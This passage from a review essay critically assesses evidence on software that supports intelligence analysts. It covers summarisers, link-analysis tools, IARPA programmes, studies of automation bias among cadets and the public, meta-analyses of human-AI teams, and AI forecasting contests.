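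The experiment also cannot show which of the three functions was responsible for the results. The students liked the summaries best, rating them 4.2 out of 5 for suitability, and were less impressed by the tags, which sometimes labelled people as places. They rated the whole tool 86 out of 100 for usability, well above the usual average of 68. These ratings are opinions, and users can be satisfied with a tool that misleads them.

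When the language model paraphrased articles in earlier versions of the summaries, it added things it had learned elsewhere. The developers therefore had it mainly cut out parts of sentences, which reduced each article to between a third and a half of its length. This makes invented facts less likely but doesn't reduce the risk of omitting facts from the article.

Researchers have also used language models to write reports for intelligence analysts, and *SmartBook* (2023) presents a system that drafts situation reports. To show that such drafts improve analysis, researchers would have to score the conclusions of analysts who use them, as well as the drafts. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, from the US Air Force's Air University, still treats it as an open question whether machine summaries can meet the standards analysts must follow. It warns that a model can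 produce different outputs from the same input and may invent its sources.

### A plot spread over many reports

Nitzl's students could answer many of their questions from a single article, but an older experiment required people to connect several documents. In *How can Visual Analytics Assist Investigative Analysis?*, Kang, Görg and Stasko gave sixteen graduate students ninety minutes to find a terrorist plot in fifty short, invented intelligence reports. Clues to the plot, an attack on American airports with surface-to-air missiles, were scattered over 23 of the reports, and the other 27 described suspicious activities unrelated to it.

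Four students worked on paper, four had a desktop keyword search, and four had software that highlighted names and places in the text. The last four used Jigsaw, a program that displays the connections between documents, people, places and organisations as graphs and lists. Two raters marked the anonymised answers. They gave a point for each correct person, event or place, deducted a point for each wrong one, and graded each written account of the plot.

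| | Average score out of 100 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 49.8 | 23 and 87 |
| Keyword search | 50.2 | 29 and 67 |
| Highlighted names | 44.4 | 15 and 81 |
| Jigsaw | 79.6 | 58 and 95 |

Kang and colleagues did not aim for statistical significance and present the scores only as suggestive. With four people in each group, one very able student can change the average a lot, and the best student working on paper beat two of the four Jigsaw users. The Jigsaw users had also watched a training video and practised for half an hour beforehand. Still, this experiment has an advantage over the German one, because its exercise had a planted solution to mark against and experts did not need to supply the answers.

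Jigsaw users could do well without reading all fifty reports, but skipping reports helps only if the software or the reader skips the unimportant ones. One Jigsaw user scored 90 after opening 23 reports, and another scored 95 after opening 31. A student working with highlighted names rather than Jigsaw also opened 31 but scored 15, the lowest score of all.

### Platforms for arguing and drafting

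IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, has also paid for software designed specifically to support reasoning. Its CREATE programme, which ended in February 2020, combined structured analytic techniques with crowdsourcing, in which many people work on the same problem online.

One of its projects, SWARM, came from the University of Melbourne. When colleagues write a report together, one usually drafts it and the rest suggest changes, so the group may never seriously consider another approach. *Crowdsourcing security intelligence*, in the university's publication Pursuit, compares this to a swarm of bees debating a single nesting site at length while overlooking better ones. On the SWARM platform, any member can post a rival analysis, the others rate it, and the group works towards a single report.

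*Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) tested the platform with working analysts, which few of these experiments did. Reports by groups on the platform scored 1.37 standard deviations higher for reasoning than reports by analysts using their organisations' usual methods. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average report from the platform would be better reasoned than about 91% of the others. But the result combines the effects of the software, the new technique and working in groups, so an agency can't tell from it whether buying the software alone would help.

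The study also measured how well analysts reasoned, not whether they were right. *Help improve reasoning evaluation in intelligence* defines a well-reasoned analysis as one whose arguments establish its conclusion. An analyst who never saw the invoice for the low-grade sensors could still write an excellent argument that the trading company was supplying a missile programme.

Good reasoning and correct answers tend to go together. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (2023), people chose the better of two written arguments about problems with known solutions. Experts picked the argument with the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time and novices 62.2%, where guessing would give 50%. But experts also preferred arguments written by larger teams, up to 85% of the time. Larger teams may well reason better, or they may simply write more thorough and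 polished reports. If the latter is true, an evaluation of SWARM's group reports might reward polish as well as accuracy.

Richards Heuer, who developed ACH, defended the emphasis on reasoning in a 2009 lecture. He argued that accuracy is a poor test of a structured technique, partly because it depends on what anyone could have known at the time. This is a reasonable objection to judging a technique by a single case, since a careful analyst with bad information will often be wrong. Over many cases, though, bad information should affect people with and without the technique about equally, so researchers could measure accuracy as well as reasoning.

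The experiments also had suitable material. *Co-Arg* (2018), which describes another CREATE project, lists invented questions such as which surface-to-air missile system "Manada" is selling to "Sindia". People had to answer from informants, intercepted messages and documents that supported different hypotheses, so they had to judge how far to believe each source. An invented case can also have a known correct answer to score them against.

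IARPA gives a different kind of evidence for SWARM's value. About a hundred Australian researchers used it in 2020 to analyse how the country might relax its COVID-19 restrictions, and delivered a report to the health minister after three weeks. The platform evidently let a large group finish a report quickly, but this doesn't show whether the report's predictions came true.

Another CREATE project, TRACE, studied how much structure analysts need. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared people who worked without help, people who followed a structured technique in a set order, and people who used TRACE's more flexible process. The flexible process produced the best reasoning. An earlier summary of the project (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2018) also favoured light structure over rigid structure. The 2021 participants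 were members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online. Working analysts may need less guidance or may be more set in their habits.

Requiring people to lay out their reasoning also has a drawback. Some argument software uses a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which the user separates a claim from its evidence and from the rule that connects the two. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, the scheme helped participants assess and explain the arguments in only one of two articles, and they generally found it difficult to put an argument into that form.

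### Comments on an analyst's own draft

IARPA's next attempt, the REASON programme launched in 2023, is developing software that requires less of the analyst. The software comments on a draft report while the analyst writes it. In SC Magazine's *Novel AI for better intel reports under development at IARPA*, programme manager Steven Rieber said that busy analysts often lack the time for a structured technique. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning.

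IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) promises that the software will not perform the analysis or write the report. The software is supposed to point out evidence that the analyst has not considered, which is a form of retrieval, but also to help determine which explanation has the strongest support. If it comments in the margin that the evidence favours duty avoidance over missile parts as the explanation, it has recommended an answer.

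IARPA planned to spend nearly four years on the work and acknowledged in its announcement that success was not guaranteed. As of autumn 2026, it does not seem to have published any results, though its plans include independent testing. GovCon Wire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023) describes three phases, each with several rounds of about twenty problems. Each problem consists of a question and a draft report.

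Twenty problems are too few to show a moderate gain in accuracy. Suppose the comments lead analysts to correct five wrong conclusions and abandon two right ones. Even if each change were equally likely to help or harm, a result at least this good would occur nearly a quarter of the time. IARPA would have to combine several rounds and score the conclusions as well as the quality of the reports.

### Finding facts and weighing them

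IARPA explains the need for REASON by citing "Curveball", the informant who invented claims about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. But the inquiry into that failure found that people had discounted or ignored contrary evidence. A better search tool helps analysts find documents they lack, but it may do little when they already have the evidence and don't believe it.

Suppose that, in the time available, half of the analysts assessing the trading company find the sensor invoice, that 60% of those who find it reach the right conclusion, and that nobody reaches it without the invoice. Then 30% of the analysts are right. A search tool that helped 90% of them find the invoice would raise this to 54%. A reasoning tool that helped 80% of those with the invoice interpret it correctly, but didn't improve the search, would raise it only to 40%. With both tools, 72% would be right. Better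 search helps more than better reasoning when analysts are missing most of the evidence, but adds almost nothing when they already have it.

The missile-site experiment, and much of the German one, tested how well people could find things. Finding more information can improve judgement indirectly. Nitzl and colleagues think the students with keyword search judged statements about the American air strike less well because they had got through fewer articles. If so, the tool improved the probability judgements by supplying facts, and the same students might have done just as well if a colleague had handed them the right five articles.

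In the Jigsaw experiment, all eight students who worked on paper or with keyword search opened all fifty reports, including the 23 that mattered, but averaged only about 50 out of 100. They had the clues but often failed to connect them or to discard the irrelevant ones. Jigsaw may have helped with that, though four users are too few to be sure. In the British test of ACH, analysts who became better at recognising useful clues did not produce more accurate probabilities.

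Researchers could separate help with finding facts from help with weighing them by giving half of their participants a large archive and the other half a short file containing every relevant document, then giving the software to half of each group. If the software improved conclusions only among people with the archive, it would be helping them to find facts. If it also improved conclusions among people with the short file, it would be helping them to weigh what they had.

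## Experiments on accepting and rejecting machine advice

When software recommends an answer, the user has to decide when to trust it. Researchers study automation bias (trusting the machine too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little) by asking people for their own answer, showing them advice that is sometimes wrong, and then letting them change their answer.

A question with two possible answers produces four situations.

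| First answer | Advice | Result of keeping the first answer | Result of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong (automation bias) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong (perhaps algorithm aversion) | Right |
| Right | Right | Right | Wrong, against the advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right, against the advice |

People show how far they trust machine advice mainly when it contradicts their own answers. Researchers also have to record whether each changed answer was better than the original. If analysts change a fifth of their answers after seeing the software's recommendations, they rely on the software to some extent, but their accuracy may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

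### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. They first did five untimed practice rounds and were told whether each answer was right. They then did ten real rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and some of its features partly or completely hidden.

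After most answers, participants received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said this adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training. They decided at random whether the advice would be right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

The advice was therefore right only about half the time, however it was described. Most participants did little better, averaging 2.65 right answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. The experiment shows how people respond to a claim that an adviser is reliable, but it cannot show whether a good adviser would have made them more accurate.

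Participants changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. To see whether this depended on knowledge of AI, Horowitz and Kahn built an index of each person's AI background from two quiz questions, their experience with programming and AI products, and how much they had heard or read about AI. After AI advice, the predicted rate of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

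This may be right, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. The published coefficients suggest that the 16% is a prediction for someone with a perfect score of 1, and the highest score anyone achieved was 0.86. At 0.86 the same model predicts about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background. If the two groups change their answers equally often, the frequency of changes can't show that one group is too suspicious and the other has good judgement.

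A separate analysis of people who scored below 60% in practice gives the explanation some support. It compares changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. Corrections made up around half of these changes among people with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most.

People also took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, since people who are bad at a task have more reason to take advice.

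Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior military staff identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That argument is reasonable for a task people can learn in five rounds. It applies poorly to an analyst with ten years' experience of procurement networks, who has more grounds for rejecting a recommendation about the trading company and may take more pride in doing so.

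### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The main comparison covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, because the harder ones hid a feature completely and participants could not always work out the right answer.

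| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct advice, as the researchers counted it | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average practice score | 77% | 52% |

The lower rates for following wrong advice, 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public, are shares of all the trials, including those in which the advice was right. If the advice was wrong in half of the trials, the cadets followed it in 20 of those 258 trials (7.8%) and the public in 143 of 796 (18.0%). The higher rates, 8.3% and 18.2%, are estimates from a statistical model that uses only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. These estimates are more useful to an agency that wants to know how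 often people will follow its software when it is wrong.

These rates probably understate the problem, because some people who received wrong advice had already given the same wrong answer and so couldn't be misled by it. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, then among those whose first answer was right, wrong advice would have changed the minds of about 11% of the cadets and about 35% of the public. These figures are rough, because the real rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft, but they suggest the gap between the groups could be wider than in the published rates.

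The size of the gap is uncertain because the cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times. In the model, their odds of doing so were about 0.4 times the public's, but the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.2 to 0.8.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may be responsible, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft in the practice rounds, so they had better reason to trust their own judgement. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. In their model, neither practice scores nor AI background had a clear effect on whether people followed wrong advice. This gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference, although such a model could miss an effect that rises and then falls as knowledge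 increases.

The groups also answered in different years, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. This is true of the first answer, but the decision to trust an AI adviser does depend on such knowledge. The cadets were also volunteers (45% of those invited) from one American academy, whereas the public came from nine countries.

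The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the public sample. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets place their trust where the evidence justifies it. That habit would be useful in a real agency if the claims about testing were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one.

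### Correct advice that people did not follow

Rejecting correct advice was far more common than following wrong advice in both groups. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. But the count of rejections seems to include many people who did not reject any advice.

The totals in the table appear to cover every easy round with AI advice, although the paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, 702 people would produce 1,560 easy rounds with advice, which is close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, compared with 516.

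If the advice was right in half of those trials, both groups "rejected" about nine-tenths of the correct advice. That is hard to believe of people who had just learned that an adviser disagreed with them. The most likely explanation is the definition of following advice, which was changing an answer to match it. Under that definition, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, received advice that it was friendly and kept the same answer would count as averse to algorithms. The published rates of 44.4% and 45.1% are therefore poor evidence of how often people turned down help they needed.

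Leaving out those who agreed from the start would not fully solve the problem. A person may keep a wrong answer because they distrust AI, or because they are sure they saw the tail clearly and would have ignored a colleague too. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two. Their comparison with human advisers helps a little, since it shows no sign of a special distrust of machines. The cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice as after human advice, and the public slightly more often after AI advice, although neither difference was statistically significant.

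The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, which is following a wrong recommendation. It could not test whether participants would miss something because the software gave no advice, since the round ended when no advice arrived. That second kind of error may well be the greater danger for users of analytic platforms, who can accept or reject only what reaches them.

### Explanations and a choice of detail

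Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, tested intelligence workers on tasks closer to their jobs. Hood, who worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), did the research during a fellowship at the National Intelligence University. In the first experiment, 75 people with a background in analysing imagery counted the four-door cars in blurred satellite pictures, and 47 finished. In the second, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA counted the mistakes in passages of text.

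Everyone received a suggested count from a fictitious AI agent. Hood drew the suggestions at random from a range centred on the right answer, so any suggestion could be far off. Some participants saw only a single number. The rest saw a table of statistics for six competing models and had to find the one that fitted the data best, following instructions they had just read. In the text experiment, Hood let half of the participants choose between the two formats and assigned one to the others.

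| Task and format | Average distance from the right count |
|---|---|
| Cars, simple | 6.06 |
| Cars, detailed | 3.94 |
| Text, simple, assigned | 4.83 |
| Text, detailed, assigned | 3.04 |
| Text, simple, chosen | 3.35 |
| Text, detailed, chosen | 3.46 |

The detailed format improved accuracy in both experiments when participants had no choice, even though the statistics were invented and contained no information about the picture or the text. People with the detailed format did not follow the AI's suggestions significantly more closely. Hood suggests that participants who did better were working harder at the task. That is plausible, since picking a model from a table takes some thought, but he found no difference in the time people spent. Because there was no software for participants to understand, an agency shouldn't conclude from these results that analysts will benefit from understanding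 how their software works.

About two-thirds of the people given a choice preferred the simple format, and allowing the choice removed that format's disadvantage. But people who chose did no better than those whom Hood assigned to the detailed format. If accuracy were the only aim, the agency could give everyone the detailed format.

Choice had a stronger effect on whether people finished. Of the 62 participants with a choice, 55 completed the text task, compared with 28 of the 62 without one. This is encouraging for an agency whose analysts abandon tools they dislike. But the dropout among people without a choice weakens the accuracy comparison, because the averages for the two assigned formats rest on 14 people each, and those who finished may differ from those who gave up. No group in Hood's experiment worked without AI suggestions, so his results can't show whether the suggestions helped.

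Hood's other two experiments used 260 members of the public and posters for made-up films. Participants played studio executives and used advice from an AI agent called Artemis to decide whether to produce each film. Hood made some of them feel like experts by giving them tips that helped in a test. He also varied whether Artemis expressed its advice in words ("likely") or as a number ("a 75-percent probability"), and whether it switched between the two after the practice rounds.

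People who did not feel like experts accepted more advice after a switch. They accepted an average of 4.9 recommendations in the first experiment, compared with 3.8 when the format stayed the same, and 4.5 compared with 3.9 in the second. The "experts" hardly responded to the switch. Changing the wording without adding evidence can apparently alter how much advice inexperienced people accept. These results are only about reliance, because the posters had no right answer except the majority's opinion. They are also limited because the "experts" had only done well in a short quiz.

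### Remedies for over-reliance

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of the research, reports that explaining a system's recommendations may make the system more acceptable to its users but often fails to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Greater effort in checking has made people less complacent about wrong recommendations, so Romeo and Conti favour explanations that prompt users to verify the advice for themselves.

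In the trading company example, software might flag the firm as suspicious and explain that the firm shares an address with a military supplier. That explanation makes the suspicion sound reasonable whether or not it is correct. A link to the invoice for the low-grade sensors would let the analyst find out that the suspicion was wrong.

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. The aircraft experiments had every participant do this, so they may understate how easily people follow software that presents its conclusion first, as a machine-drafted assessment does. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested this remedy and two other ways of making people think: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs made people less likely to accept a simulated AI's wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations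 did. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a finding first therefore reduced their reliance on the AI without making that reliance more selective. By the joint-accuracy formula given earlier, this can easily lower accuracy when the software is usually right.

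Software can also display a confidence level for each prediction. In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy tested this by asking people to predict strangers' incomes with the help of a statistical model. When people saw the model's confidence level, their trust followed it more closely, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Knowing that the confidence level is low helps only if the person can predict that case more accurately than the model, and people may find the same cases difficult.

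In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Starting the engine's answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with it less often and answer more accurately, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. A similar phrase without the "I" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Such wording can help only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and an agency would have to check that for its own software.

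Less evidence supports exposing people to machine errors during training. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Those whose training included rare software failures checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though often still not thoroughly enough. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked less. This small experiment is stronger evidence that the training improved checking than that it improved final decisions.

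Analysts probably need such training most when their software is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. After a hundred correct recommendations in a row, analysts have little reason to check the next one unless their agency occasionally plants a wrong one.

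*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes people who follow a machine without looking at readily available contrary evidence from people who follow it despite knowing about that evidence. A prompt to check the sources may help an analyst who never opens an invoice that contradicts the software. But an analyst who has read the invoice and still signs the software's conclusion needs something else, such as more confidence in their own reading or a manager who doesn't penalise disagreement.

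Practical guidance tends to go beyond what these experiments have tested. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) proposes changes to training, design and procedures, based on accidents and incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence systems. These cases help identify what went wrong but can't show how many mistakes each remedy would have prevented. An agency could measure each remedy's effect by introducing one at a time for a randomly chosen half of its analysts, then comparing how many wrong recommendations each half accepts and how many right ones it rejects.

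## Comparing the person, the machine and the two together

Experiments on advice show how often people follow software, but an agency also needs to know whether the person or the software should make the final judgement. That requires scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. The West Point experiment could not usefully provide these because its advice was random.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The tasks included classifying images and spotting fake hotel reviews. Many experiments tested several conditions, which gave 370 results in total.

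Vaccaro and colleagues put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for small samples. If analysts alone average 70% of answers right, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and analysts with software average 76.4%, then g is 0.64. This is the average advantage the study found for people and machines together over people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 74% of unassisted people.

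On average, the combinations did worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In the same invented example, the software alone would have scored 78.7%. A little of this shortfall may be an artefact, because even when person and machine are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and the combination is then compared with that lucky score.

| Experiments | Combination against the better party (g) | 95% confidence interval |
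|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than machine | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| Machine better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a machine can do well. Writing up an assessment of the trading company is partly a creative task, but judging whether it is buying missile parts is a decision. The software could therefore improve how an agency's reports are written without improving the judgements in them.

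The last two rows show the reversal. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with one research team's experiments, in which the software was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. By the joint-accuracy formula, they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, which was still below the software's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. That seems likely, but whether people were stronger or weaker than the software was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the tasks may contribute.

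In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's output. The average loss therefore applies mostly to systems that let a person overrule the machine. Only three experiments assigned person and machine separate parts of the task in advance, and the small gain in those experiments (g = 0.22) was not statistically significant.

### Feedback and newer systems

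Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the machine. Their reanalysis, first released in December 2025 and revised in August 2026, covered the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments. The typical study had a single session of about thirty questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

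With feedback, the person and the AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This makes sense because someone who learns that the software was wrong can look back at its explanation and see what to distrust next time.

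The evidence is weak, though. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 results and is compatible with values from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues say that only randomised experiments could establish causation. They also warn that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning, and an analyst of a missile programme rarely gets feedback that is prompt and clear. An agency might do better by training analysts on old cases with known answers.

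Generative AI does not seem to have changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) reported 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People and machines together beat people alone by 0.53 on average. In the 171 results that included the machine alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 when the researchers left out experiments with unusual results.

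The gain of 0.53 combines different kinds of improvement, including speed, so an analyst who reached the same conclusion faster would count as performing better. Gains were also larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they consider too small for a formal test of reliability. A second AI agreed with 83% to 90% of the decisions about inclusion. They also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but they made many such tests without correcting for the number of comparisons, and treat this finding as a hypothesis to test.

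### Averaging two judgements and overruling one

A person and a machine can also work separately and have their answers combined arithmetically. Suppose the trading company is buying missile parts and a second company is not. An analyst and a software program each estimate the probability that each company is guilty.

| | First company (guilty) | Second company (innocent) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
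| Analyst | 90% | 60% | 0.185 |
| Software | 50% | 10% | 0.130 |
| Average of the two | 70% | 35% | 0.106 |
| Analyst always picks the better answer | 90% | 10% | 0.010 |
| Analyst always picks the worse answer | 50% | 60% | 0.305 |

Averaging the analyst's and the software's answers beats either alone, and it doesn't require knowing which of them is right about which company. An analyst who can overrule the software could do far better or far worse than the average, depending on how well they can tell which answer to trust. Choosing between the two answers by coin toss would give an expected score of about 0.158, which is worse than always using the software's answer.

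Averaging doesn't always help. On any question, the squared error of the average is the mean of the two squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared gap between the two probabilities. It follows that the average beats the software when

H − M < D/2

where H is the analyst's Brier score, M is the software's, and D is the average squared gap. Here H − M is 0.055 and D/2 is about 0.103, so averaging pays. It would stop paying if the analyst were much less accurate, or if the two nearly always agreed. An agency can measure D straight away, but it needs ground truth to measure H and M.

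According to Berger and colleagues, synergy is well documented when people and AI judge independently and a formula combines their answers. But combining answers can reduce accuracy when one partner is much weaker. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) describes a working paper that tested how well language models, 346 managers and three trained investors could predict which of thirty projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual ranking, while the people's ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. Adding the people's forecasts to a strong model's reduced accuracy. The study's 870 comparisons between projects all reuse the same thirty outcomes, so they provide less evidence than 870 independent comparisons would.

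The agency could give more weight to whichever of the two is more accurate, as long as it had enough scored forecasts to choose the weights. It would also have to record the analyst's answer before showing them the software's. If the analyst has already adjusted their answer towards the software's, an average counts the software's answer twice.

### Forecasting world events

IARPA has tested combinations of people and machines on questions similar to those analysts face. Its Hybrid Forecasting Competition covered subjects such as battle deaths, elections, disease and oil prices. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues tested one of the systems, SAGE, on 398 questions over eight months of 2019 (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2024).

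SAGE had 547 forecasters from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. At random, some saw only historical data, while others could also see forecasts from statistical models where these existed. A control group of 538 people used a different platform that showed them neither. SAGE's best combined forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.307, about 10% better than the control group's best score of 0.340. (These scores run from 0 to 2.)

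Not all of that gain came from machines. SAGE's best method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that using SAGE's formula to combine the control group's forecasts alone would have produced about 31% of the gain. Adding SAGE's own forecasters brought this to 97%, and including the models' forecasts in the final average added only the last 3%.

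This calculation understates the models' contribution, because many of SAGE's forecasters had already seen the models' predictions. On questions the strongest model covered, combined forecasts from people who could see the models' predictions were 6% better than those from people who could not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Benjamin and colleagues found that, at the individual level, seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones.

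The models were about as accurate as people on average but tended to do well on different questions, so averaging the two should have helped. Faulty data led to a few very bad machine forecasts, which limited the gain. The models helped more when there were fewer human forecasts. When the researchers deleted some of these at random, combined accuracy fell less if the models were included. An agency with too many questions for its analysts might value that more than the small gain in accuracy.

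In a trial first published in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people six forecasting questions. Some could consult a language model told to reason like a superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. They were about a quarter more accurate than a control group, which had a weaker model that offered no forecasts. But a second assistant, told to be overconfident and to neglect how common events usually are, helped almost as much. When the researchers left out one unusual question, the improvement over the control group was 41% with the first assistant and 29% with the second. With only six questions, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from good advice and how much from having any capable assistant to argue with.

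### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench is a continuing test that scores AI systems and superforecasters on their predictions of future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems working alone had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of these systems, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets.

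However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and estimates how they would have done on later questions. Entrants also see the current price on the market questions, so they start with other people's forecast.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares the two more directly by giving ten of its professional forecasters and the ten best bots the same questions in the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus compares the teams' median forecasts on yes-or-no questions, and a negative head-to-head score means the bots did worse. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −1.25 on 99 questions in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for that summer. The professionals' lead in those last two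 seasons could easily be luck.

In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots evidently brought the team closer to the professionals than any single bot came. But adding weak bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

People and bots also compete in the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". His caution carries some weight because Preseen benefits when people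 take such victories seriously.

He adds that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. If so, some of the human scores in these contests may reflect the work of a person and a machine together. The contests therefore show that AI can match very good forecasters on public questions, but not how much a skilled analyst would improve or worsen such a system's forecasts. The contest scores also can't be compared directly with the Canadian analysts' Brier scores, because the questions were different.

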